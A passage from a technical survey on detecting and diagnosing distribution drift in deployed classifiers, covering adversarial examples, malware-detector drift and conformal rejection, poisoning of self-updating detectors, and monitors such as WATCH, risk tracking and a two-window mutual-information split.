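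AMR came close to the accuracy of retraining on all the new data, with far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10 with a memory of 500, it needed 125 labelled examples per class instead of 5,000, and on CIFAR-100 it needed 10 instead of 500. With a larger memory, it needed 1,250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. Without AMR, a larger memory also made drift more damaging, probably because the model kept training on old examples for longer.

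These results show that a modest number of new labels can repair a model after a large change in appearance. They don't test a change in the labels, because the main experiments created drift by distorting the images. An undistorted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so AMR deletes examples whose labels are still correct and which would be useful if the old conditions returned. Its detector could also miss an exchange of labels between classes, the kind of change that relabelling handles best. If the two classes had similar entropies, the test might find no difference in either, although comparing the new labels with the model's predictions would reveal the exchange at once.

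## Malware and adversarial examples: inputs changed by an attacker

In most of the cases so far, the inputs shifted because a population changed or a sensor failed. An attacker changes them on purpose, looking for places where the learned boundary differs from the true one. An adversarial example is an input built this way to make a classifier wrong.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

Suppose an attacker alters an image x to produce an image x*. Let f be the classifier and O an "oracle" that gives the true label of any input, in practice a panel of people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines two kinds of adversarial example. In both, f classifies x correctly and x* is within a distance ε of x.

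- In a sensitivity-based example, f(x*) differs from f(x), while O(x*) is assumed to equal O(x). A handwritten 3 still looks like a 3, but its representation has crossed the learned boundary and the classifier outputs 5. The prediction should have stayed the same.
- In an invariance-based example, f(x*) equals f(x), but O(x*) differs from O(x). Changing 20 pixels turns the 3 into a 5 for human readers, and the classifier still outputs 3. The prediction should have changed.

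Here, "should have changed" refers to a comparison between two different images. The correct label for each image has not changed, so P(Y|X) is fixed and both attacks are virtual drift. They work because the learned boundary was already wrong for some inputs.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the second kind in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) and pointed out that one image can belong to both. An image that people read as a 3 and the classifier reads as an 8 is sensitivity-based if the attacker started from a 3, and invariance-based if the attacker started from an 8.

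To show how much a classifier can ignore, researchers built a network that can reconstruct an image from its output. The output consists of 1,000 class scores and a remainder that is not used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and computed the image that would produce this output. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network otherwise performed like an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, against 30.4% for the standard network ResNet-18. A similar attack also worked on a conventional network. A monitor that tracks only class scores or margins would not detect such a change in an image's content, even when the change is complete.

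### Why no single radius prevents both

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer searches for the most damaging change to the input of size ε or less and trains the model to predict the original label. This method assumes that no change of that size alters the true label.

How far an input moves doesn't determine whether its label changes. In the two-dimensional classifier from the discussion of margins, the label is 1 when x₁ > 0, and the input is at (1, 0). Moving it 1.1 units to (−0.1, 0) changes the label, but moving it 3 units to (1, 3) doesn't. A model that keeps its prediction within a radius of 1 therefore has no guarantee at (1, 3), and one that keeps it within a radius of 3 will be wrong at (−0.1, 0).

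Tramèr and colleagues prove this for any distance that is "misaligned" with the oracle, meaning that some input is at least as close to an input of another class as to one of its own. They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

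A classifier can still avoid both weaknesses, since the true rule, x₁ > 0, gets both points right. The proof shows only that fixing a radius in which predictions may not change doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

### Asking people for the new label

Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit to look more like that image, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and original digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

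When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the label of 37% of digits, and changes made by hand succeeded for 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% and changes made by hand for 26%. A separate attack that changed only a few pixels, by any amount, succeeded for 55%.

The table shows how often three models agreed with people's new labels for digits whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a defence whose developers had reported 60% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.4.

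| Model | Few pixels changed | Limit of 0.3 | Limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

The undefended model did best in every column. Some of the percentages are based on a few dozen digits, but models trained against larger changes also agreed with people less often, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported the same pattern earlier.

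Although one model was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, it still mislabeled many of the altered digits. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched theirs on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct even when the change turns the digit into a different one.

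Such models still score well on ordinary tests because the data contains few digits that lie between two classes. They can also rely on features that happen to predict the label in this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fair sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so after large changes to the image, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, although models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

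### Later evidence

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tests training on both kinds of adversarial example at once. An undefended network correctly classified 0% of 100 sensitivity-based digits and 80% of 100 invariance-based ones. Ordinary adversarial training changed these figures to 89% and 58%. Training on both kinds gave a better balance, 79% and 71%, but for each kind a more specialised model did better. It also depended on people labelling the altered digits. Retraining the undefended network with labels from the program that generated the digits instead reduced its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

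The assumption behind sensitivity-based examples also fails for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that stayed correct on 73.7% of 10,000 images under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same label as the network, so the attack had probably changed the true label and the network had been right to change its prediction.

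Excluding the 727 images raises the classifier's score to 79.5%. Only three people labelled the images, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. But the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, far less than in the MNIST tests.

The size of a change therefore doesn't determine whether the label changed, so the margin bound can't show whether a prediction should change. There is also no simple way to recognise a misleading change afterwards. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) applied ordinary image augmentations to sensitivity-based examples. About 86% of those that rarely fooled other models went back to the correct label. But examples from a standard attack kept the wrong label about 95% of the time, so checking whether augmentation changes the label would miss most of them.

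### What changes when malware changes

Malware detectors constantly face attackers. They classify a program as malicious or benign from features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Some also assign malware to a family, a group of related programs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) separates research on how malware evolves from research on how this affects classifiers. This distinction is useful because a program can change a lot without requiring a different prediction.

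Suppose an attacker rewrites a program from a known malware family to disguise its code. The new version does the same harm, so its label should stay "malicious". If the old or new features determine the label, this is virtual drift, and a detector that now outputs "benign" has a faulty decision boundary.

A new malware family may expand the inputs into a new region, with combinations of features that the training data never contained. A detector that only separates malicious from benign programs may still classify the family's programs correctly, but one that names families can't do so until someone adds a label for the new family.

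If the new family has the same features as harmless programs, the drift is real. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives this as its example of a change in P(Y|X). The features lack something relevant, just as the robot lacked a sensor for latitude. The paper also notes that access to a phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but not in a messaging app. A detector that doesn't record an app's purpose can't distinguish these cases.

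A change of policy is the clearest case of real drift. If a company starts counting programs that track users for advertising as malicious, the correct label for those programs changes. Their code stays the same, so comparing old and new programs cannot reveal the decision.

Such policies are built into the data that researchers use. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) counts an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flag it and benign if none does, and leaves out apps with one to three flags. Moving the threshold would immediately relabel some apps, and a change in the antivirus products might do the same. The dataset includes the raw flag counts, so other researchers can test different thresholds.

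Security researchers usually call all these changes concept drift because it is very hard to determine how much error each type causes, as Barbero and colleagues explain. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguishes inter-class drift, a change among families such as the arrival of a new one, from intra-class drift, a change within a class such as a disguised variant. Neither term indicates whether P(Y|X) has changed.

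### Accuracy on later programs

A random split into training and test data lets a detector learn from programs that appeared after the ones it is tested on. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) recounts that TESSERACT, a framework for testing malware detectors, showed that this inflates results. Recent benchmarks keep programs in chronological order. *LAMDA* (2025) covers over a million Android apps from 1,380 families between 2013 and 2025, excluding 2015. McNdroid covers the same years with 858,859 apps, and adds records of how each app behaves when it runs and which of its functions call each other.

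Kamol and colleagues tested six types of model. Using features from the apps' files, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had an average F1 score of 92% when the training and test apps came from the same period. The score fell to 40% on later apps and 36% on even later ones. Combining several kinds of features raised the 36% to 48%, but this was the best of several combinations, and the results varied widely between test periods.

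LightGBM's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell much less, from 98% to 82% and then 84%. The F1 score depends on both the threshold and the share of malware in the data, so some of the loss may come from an unsuitable threshold or a new mix of apps. An operator should check this before retraining the whole model.

*Moirae* (2026) reports a similar decline for older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one of them, CL-Malware, fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. Moirae uses AI agents that run each app and judge its behaviour, without training on old examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, but it missed about 23% of malware from 2021, partly because some programs did nothing harmful while the agents ran them. The comparison may favour Moirae if its underlying models had already learned about malware from the test years.

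These tests show that old detectors become unreliable, but none of them separates virtual from real drift. Accuracy could fall because of disguised variants, new families or a change in how antivirus products assign labels.

### Conformal rejection

Analysts can't check every program. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on the Google Play Store, and a capacity of about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. A detector therefore has to select which programs to send to analysts.

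*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method based on conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new example is compared with earlier ones. The classifier predicts a label for a program. Transcend then computes a p-value, the share of earlier examples with that label that are at least as unusual as the program. If the p-value is below the threshold set for that label, Transcend rejects the prediction and holds the program for analysis.

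Barbero and colleagues found two problems with the original version. It had to train a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of computing time on their data. It had also been tested on two separate datasets joined to imitate drift, which made the new programs unusually easy to recognise. They developed faster versions, called Transcendent, and tested them on about 259,000 Android apps. The classifier was a linear SVM trained on apps from 2014, and the test apps covered the next four years.

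Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. Its F1 score averaged about 0.48 over the four years. On the predictions that Transcendent kept, the average was 0.76 with a single set of calibration examples and 0.95 with a vote among ten. The single-set version took 11.5 hours of computing time.

These results are strong evidence that rejection removes many errors, but one of the paper's conclusions goes too far. Barbero and colleagues write that, in some versions, every rejected prediction would have been wrong, because the F1 score on rejected programs was zero. F1 ignores benign programs that the classifier labels correctly, so a score of zero means only that the classifier caught none of the rejected malware.

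They also conclude that p-values work much better than the classifier's own probabilities, which gave an average F1 score of only 0.39 in the single-set version. With a linear SVM, however, both measures normally increase with distance from the boundary, so they should rank the programs within each predicted label in the same order. The difference probably comes more from where the thresholds ended up than from better information about drift.

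For the same reason, when Transcendent uses an SVM, it accepts malware that falls far on the benign side of the decision boundary, which margin monitoring also misses.

The number of rejections could also be a problem. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well within the review capacity of 80, but the dataset contained only about 140 apps a day. At the same rate, a store with 10,000 new apps a day would have to review well over a thousand a day.

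### DREAM

DREAM also selects programs for analysts, but it tests whether the classifier's prediction stays the same when the program's features are reconstructed. The reconstruction comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. Part of the code represents behaviours that analysts recognise, such as stealing information, remote control or secret downloads. The rest represents other differences between families.

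In training, the autoencoder learns to rebuild its inputs, keep families apart, and identify the listed behaviours. It also learns to produce reconstructions that the classifier treats like the originals. For a new program x with reconstruction x̂, the drift score is

−log M_ŷ(x) + λ × [−Σ M_c(x) log M_c(x̂)],

where M_c is the probability that the classifier gives to label c, ŷ is its predicted label, and λ is a weight. The first term is high when the classifier is unsure about the original. The second is high when the classifier is unsure or the reconstruction changes its prediction.

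Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the original input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reconstruction gets the same probabilities, the second term is 0.33 before weighting. If the reconstruction gets 0.2 and 0.8, the term is 1.47. A high score suggests that the behaviours and patterns learned from old malware describe the program poorly, but it does not show which label is right.

He and colleagues tested DREAM on new families by leaving one of eight families out of the training data at a time. On two datasets with three classifiers each, its average AUROC was a relative 11% to 12% higher than Transcendent's. They also tested how well DREAM picked out a malware detector's errors on apps from 2016 to 2020. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.66 for Transcendent and 0.65 for the classifier's own probabilities. Drift detectors can go out of date too: the AUROC of CADE, which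 measures distance from known classes, fell from 0.72 in 2016 to 0.49 in 2020, no better than guessing.

After an alarm, analysts correct both the program's label and its list of behaviours, and DREAM updates the classifier and the autoencoder together. In one test, retraining on 20 newly labelled programs gave an F1 score of 0.53 with labels alone and 0.93 with DREAM. With 100 programs, the scores were 0.92 and 0.98. DREAM's advantage is largest when labels are scarce, but it also uses more information about each program, because analysts describe the behaviour as well as giving a label. The gain was much smaller for some classifiers, at about 2% with 100 programs in one case.

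### Updates that an attacker can influence

Regular updates help a detector keep up with new malware, but they also let attackers supply some of its training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker submits inputs chosen to make the next version of the model worse. The risk is greatest when the system trains on its own predictions. If it labels new malware harmless and then trains on that label, the next version will be more likely to make the same mistake.

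This can happen even when nobody attempts poisoning. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, combines five simple models and updates them with labels from their own weighted vote. A filter is meant to exclude the votes of models for which a new app looks unusual. When Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver over two years, the updates kept its performance stable at first, but it deteriorated in the last four months as wrong labels led to worse models and more wrong labels. The filter had rejected more correct predictions than it kept. In the Moirae comparison, DroidEvolver's F1 score fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 60% on apps from 2021.

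Test-time adaptation has a similar weakness, because methods such as Tent also learn from their own predictions on inputs that anyone may have supplied.

The most direct defence is to have analysts label programs before the model learns from them. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that this can limit poisoning of malware classifiers, and they cite other work in which an existing drift detector also caught adversarial malware. The attacker keeps some influence, however, by helping to decide which programs reach the analysts. An attacker could also fill the queue with strange but harmless programs, leaving analysts less time for dangerous ones.

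DREAM has some protection against wrong labels. When 10% of the labels for 50 new programs were wrong, its F1 score was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for ordinary retraining. But an attacker would choose the most damaging errors, and He and colleagues state that deliberate attacks are outside the scope of their work.

An operator can also keep a set of programs with trusted labels out of the training data and test every update to the classifier on it before deployment. If the new version does worse, the operator keeps the old one. The test can detect errors only on the kinds of program in the set, so the operator has to keep adding newly analysed malware. Old entries also have to be relabelled whenever the policy on what counts as malicious changes.

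## WATCH: adapting to mild input shifts and raising an alarm on the rest

The malware benchmarks show that detectors get worse over time, but not which kind of drift is responsible. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that is meant to distinguish virtual drift from real concept change. It adapts to mild input shifts without raising an alarm. When it can't adapt, it raises an alarm and then suggests a cause.

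Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. In the simplified version, which uses simulated data, age is the only input. Three things might happen after deployment:

- More of the patients are young adults. The training data contains many of them, and their risk is lower and easier to predict, so this input shift is benign.
- The patients are much older than those in the training data. This is also an input shift, but the model has no experience with such patients.
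- A new microbe causes severe illness in children. The patients' ages stay the same, but a child's risk of sepsis goes up, so this is real drift.

### From prediction errors to a bettor's wealth

WATCH starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a prediction fits the outcome. For a numerical prediction, the score is the absolute error, |y − prediction|. The operator computes it for n labelled calibration patients whom the model did not train on. When a new patient's outcome arrives, WATCH computes that score too and converts it into a conformal p-value:

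p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

The count of equal scores includes the new patient's own score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If four of 99 calibration patients have larger errors than the new patient, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. Transcend computes a similar p-value for a program, but without using the true label.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, every rank is equally likely and p is uniform between 0 and 1. The same scores also give a prediction interval, which is the set of outcomes that would have a p-value above 0.1. The interval contains the true outcome 90% of the time, and this percentage is called its coverage.

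One low p-value is weak evidence, so WATCH accumulates evidence with the same kind of imaginary bets as POEM. Each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where the stake ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε at −1, a p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40%. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its current value.

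It follows that

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching c. The expected wealth can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so the probability of reaching c can't exceed 1/c. With c = 100, the false-alarm probability is at most 1% over the whole life of the system, even if the operator checks after every patient. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise the alarm.

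The bettor doesn't know in advance whether a shift will produce low or high p-values, so WATCH averages five betting strategies that differ in how readily they move money between stakes. One of them always divides its money equally and never loses any, so the total can't fall below 0.2. This limits how much the bettor has to win back after a shift, since bets placed before it tend to lose money. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports that the median delay of another conformal martingale grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unshifted observations.

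### What the weights change

A standard conformal martingale tests whether the order of the data is irrelevant, which roughly means that nothing has changed. It would raise an alarm when more young adults arrive, because the predictions would have become more accurate. The prediction errors for young adults are small, so their p-values are high, and the bettor makes money by betting on high p-values.

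WATCH avoids this by giving calibration patients unequal weights:

p = Σ wᵢ × (1 if score i is larger, u if it is equal, 0 if it is smaller).

The weights sum to 1 and are proportional to an estimate of the density ratio used in importance weighting. WATCH estimates this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The null hypothesis changes from "nothing changed" to "only P(X) changed, and by the estimated density ratio".

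Suppose half of the calibration patients are under 40, but 90% are after deployment, and the model's errors are always smaller for these patients than for older ones. Without weights, a young patient's p-value lies between 0.5 and 1 and an older patient's between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.70, so a bettor who bets on high p-values gains 20% per patient on average. Weighting by the correct density ratio, 1.8 for young patients and 0.2 for older ones, spreads young patients' p-values evenly from 0.1 to 1 and older patients' from 0 to 0.1. The combined p-values are uniform again, so no bet is profitable on average.

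Reweighting can't handle the much older population. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that weighted p-values, like other uses of importance weights, fail outside the range of the original data. The new patient's own weight then makes up most of the total weight. Once it reaches 0.1 of the total, the 90% prediction interval contains every possible outcome. WATCH penalises this by setting u to 0, which makes the p-value low. If the patient's own weight is 0.9 of the total, p can't exceed 0.1 whatever the outcome. The alarm therefore shows only that the calibration data can't support the predictions, and even a model that happened to predict well for very old patients would trigger it.

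### Diagnosis with two martingales

WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, with a nonconformity score based on an input's distance from its nearest neighbours. The main martingale starts with equal weights and adapts them only once the input martingale's wealth passes a threshold. WATCH diagnoses the shift from which of the two martingales raise an alarm.

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Suggested diagnosis |
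|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild input shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme input shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Real drift |

The new microbe belongs in the last row. The age distribution is unchanged, so the input martingale detects no shift and the weights stay equal. Errors for children grow, so their p-values fall and the main martingale raises an alarm.

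*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) targets concept shift differently, by comparing each input only with other inputs that have the same label, which tests for a change in P(X|Y). Virtual drift usually changes P(X|Y) too, so an alarm from this test doesn't show whether the cause is virtual drift or concept shift, a distinction WATCH is meant to make.

### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets (medical expenditure, bike sharing and superconductors) and on corrupted images. In the medical data, they simulated a benign shift towards younger, better-educated patients after the first 500 of 3,000 test examples. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though its intervals' coverage had risen above the 90% target. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near the target and raised no alarm.

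They then changed the relation between inputs and labels by biasing the labels according to certain inputs. The main comparison was with the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which monitors a model's average loss, in this case the share of outcomes outside the prediction interval. The table gives the average number of examples before detection over 200 runs. In the first three columns, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The last two columns use a weaker standard, an average of at least 20,000 examples before a false alarm.

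| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Risk tracking | WATCH, weaker standard | Risk tracking, weaker standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict standard, WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking, partly because its task is easier. WATCH can respond to any change in the distribution of errors, while risk tracking has to establish that the average loss has risen. Under the weaker standard, the two methods were equally fast on the bike data. The standard martingale matched WATCH throughout, as expected when there is no input shift for the weights to correct. In a later re-implementation by Oda, WATCH took only 34 to 51 examples to detect drift on STAGGER.

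On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm when the corruption was mild and more than half of the images were clean, but raised one when the corruption was most severe. Across all corruption types, it produced about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale, but missed slightly more of the mildest shifts. These image results are somewhat biased in WATCH's favour, because Prinster and colleagues mixed corrupted images into its validation data to improve the weights. An operator would not have such images before the shift.

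Finally, they ran both martingales on the medical data under a benign input shift, an extreme input shift and a real drift. The average wealth followed the expected pattern in all three cases. They did not report how often a single run gave the right diagnosis, which an operator would need to know.

### A correction to the theory

The 1/c bound requires the p-values to be independent under the null hypothesis. The first four versions of the paper stated that weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues found this error while using Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to review the theory. Their counterexample has three observations, the third of which depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who exploits this gains 8.3% on average even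 though the null hypothesis is true.

The corrected theorem adds the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. WATCH's null hypothesis already meets this condition because it assumes patients are independent, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

WATCH has another gap as Prinster and colleagues run it. Once adaptation begins, they stop adding patients to the calibration set. This saves computation and avoids a weakness of standard martingales, in which scores from after the shift join the reference pool and make later ones look normal. But every later p-value then depends on the same calibration patients. If their errors happen to be unusually small, all new patients look slightly abnormal, and the martingale may grow even though nothing has changed. The 1% bound therefore also assumes that the calibration scores match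 their true distribution exactly, which is nearly true only for a large set.

Unequal weights make the calibration set effectively smaller. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the variance of the coverage also depends on which scores receive the large weights. This variance differed by up to a factor of two across three shifts with the same average squared weight, and so the same effective sample size by the usual formula.

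### What weakens the diagnosis

An alarm from the weighted martingale is evidence that P(Y|X) changed, that the density ratio is wrong, or both, but it doesn't show which. Pournaderi makes the same point about a related test, which compares the weighted calibration scores with scores from a small labelled sample of new data.

Prinster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which no straight line separates the new inputs from the old. WATCH raised an alarm when they estimated the ratio with logistic regression, but adapted to the same shift without an alarm when they used a neural network. WATCH can therefore report an "extreme input shift" just because the estimator was inadequate. Even with a good estimator, a moderate shift can look extreme at first because there are few new inputs to learn from.

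An operator could check the weights separately. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes sequential tests for whether the inputs have moved beyond a preset range and whether a given set of weights balances old and new inputs. If the weights passed and the weighted martingale still raised an alarm, real drift would be the more likely explanation.

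WATCH also has no separate diagnosis for both drifts happening at once. Suppose the new microbe arrives in the same month as the hospital opens a ward for the elderly. Both martingales raise an alarm, and the table suggests an extreme input shift. An operator who believed this might collect data on elderly patients and keep the children's old labels, which no longer reflect their risk. Label shift, which usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), can cause the same mistake. The experiments tested each type of shift on its own, so they don't show how often this would happen.

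The opposite mistake is also possible. If the input martingale misses a shift, perhaps because the shift is gradual or affects only a few of many features, the weights stay equal. The main martingale may then raise an alarm on its own, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the labels had changed.

Some real drift does not trigger an alarm from either martingale. Pournaderi gives the example of two outcome distributions that are mirror images around the prediction. If patients' risk used to be two points above the prediction and is now two points below it, the absolute errors are unchanged. A signed error would reveal this change, so the choice of score determines which real drifts WATCH can detect.

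Late labels cause a different problem. The input martingale can update as soon as patients arrive, but the main one can't update until their outcomes are known. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that labels after deployment are slow and costly to obtain. Until they arrive, extreme and mild input shifts both set off only the input alarm, so the operator should treat an input alarm alone as reassuring only once enough outcomes have come in.

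### Tracking the model's risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an operator should test directly for harm instead of classifying the shift. They object to standard conformal martingales because the evidence doesn't track harm. In their simulations, a slow change in the shares of two labels produced similar martingale paths whether the change was harmless or made the classifier much less accurate.

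Their method monitors risk, which here means the expected loss. The loss can be the error rate or any other measure with a fixed range. Before deployment, the operator uses held-out labelled data to compute an upper bound U on the original risk, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S. As new labels arrive, the method updates a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, this bound holds at all times simultaneously. The method raises an alarm when

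L_t > U + tolerance.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds fails, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds for any kind of shift, including one that is still developing, and even if labels arrive late or in batches. Ordinary confidence bounds don't give this guarantee. When Podkopaev and Ramdas rechecked a standard bound as data came in, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10%.

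In a test on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only one of three distortions (motion blur, a zigzag line and moving the digit within the image) consistently triggered an alarm. It was moving the digit, which to people looks the least harmful. In a test on photographs with three levels of fog and a tolerance of 5 percentage points for lost coverage, only the thickest fog consistently triggered an alarm.

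Averaging since deployment makes the method slow to respond to late changes. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 examples and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average doesn't reach 15% until another 1,000 examples have arrived, so the method isn't supposed to raise an alarm before then. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every time step and stops when any of them raises an alarm. It responds faster, but it bounds the average time between false alarms rather than the probability of ever raising one. The last column of the table above refers to this version.

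### Adding predicted labels

Risk tracking needs true labels, which may be scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with labels predicted by a second model, or by the deployed model itself. At each step, their method (PPRM) estimates the risk as

η × (average loss on unlabelled inputs, using predicted labels)
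+ (average loss on labelled inputs, using true labels)
− η × (average loss on labelled inputs, using predicted labels).

The last two lines correct for mistakes in the predicted labels. Suppose η is 1 and the predicted labels imply an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled set. On a small labelled set, they imply 10% but the true rate is 15%. The estimate is then 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%.

The first and last terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predicted labels are. PPRM raises alarms by the same rule as ordinary risk tracking, and its false-alarm probability is also at most δ_S + δ_T. The operator must choose η using only earlier data, and at each step the labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution. If analysts labelled only suspicious-looking inputs, as they often do with malware, the correction would be wrong and the guarantee would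 not apply.

Good predicted labels reduce the estimate's variance. Suppose the deployed model's true error rate and its error rate according to the predicted labels are both 20%, and the two kinds of error have a correlation of 0.8. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and η at 1, the variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.075. But a single estimate can now lie between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that PPRM is faster than labels alone only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of this wider range, so they adjust η according to how well the predicted labels have matched the true ones so far.

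Their experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs, and the average risk exceeded its limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and ordinary risk tracking did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels did not raise an alarm during the test.

In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average risk exceeded the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. The alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, predicted the labels, and at about step 509 when the weakest did.

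These gains are modest. The experiments also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, whereas the WATCH comparison allowed 1%. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

Neither form of risk tracking distinguishes virtual drift from real concept change, and error-rate detectors don't either. In the test with harder questions, the correct answer to each question stayed the same, so the drift was virtual. If the correct answers had changed instead and caused the same number of errors, the alarm would have been identical.

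Risk tracking also has the other limits of error-rate alarms. In the worked example, it would eventually raise an alarm in case (b), where retraining can't help, and would raise none in case (c) with shifted inputs, where some predictions should change.

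## The two-axis monitor: diagnosing the drift before choosing a response

Risk tracking detects that a model has become worse but not why. WATCH infers the cause from two separate martingales. In *What Changed?*, Oda proposes a monitor that compares an old window of labelled data with a recent one. It splits the difference into one part for the inputs and one for the relation between inputs and labels, and the operator chooses a response according to which part is large.

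### Splitting the difference between two windows

Mix the two windows in equal numbers, and let Z record whether an example is old or recent. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about Z. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X).

The first term on the right, the input term, is zero if P(X) hasn't changed and grows as the inputs of the two windows become easier to tell apart. The second, the relation term, measures how much information the label adds about Z once the input is known. Without real drift, the label adds none, so the relation term is zero however far the inputs have moved.

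To estimate the terms, the monitor trains two classifiers, or discriminators, to guess which window an example came from. One receives only X and the other receives X and Y. Their score on held-out examples is the cross-entropy (CE), the average of −log of the probability they gave to the correct window. Since Z starts with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69,

I(Z;X) ≈ ln 2 − CE(Z|X), and
I(Z;Y|X) ≈ CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y).

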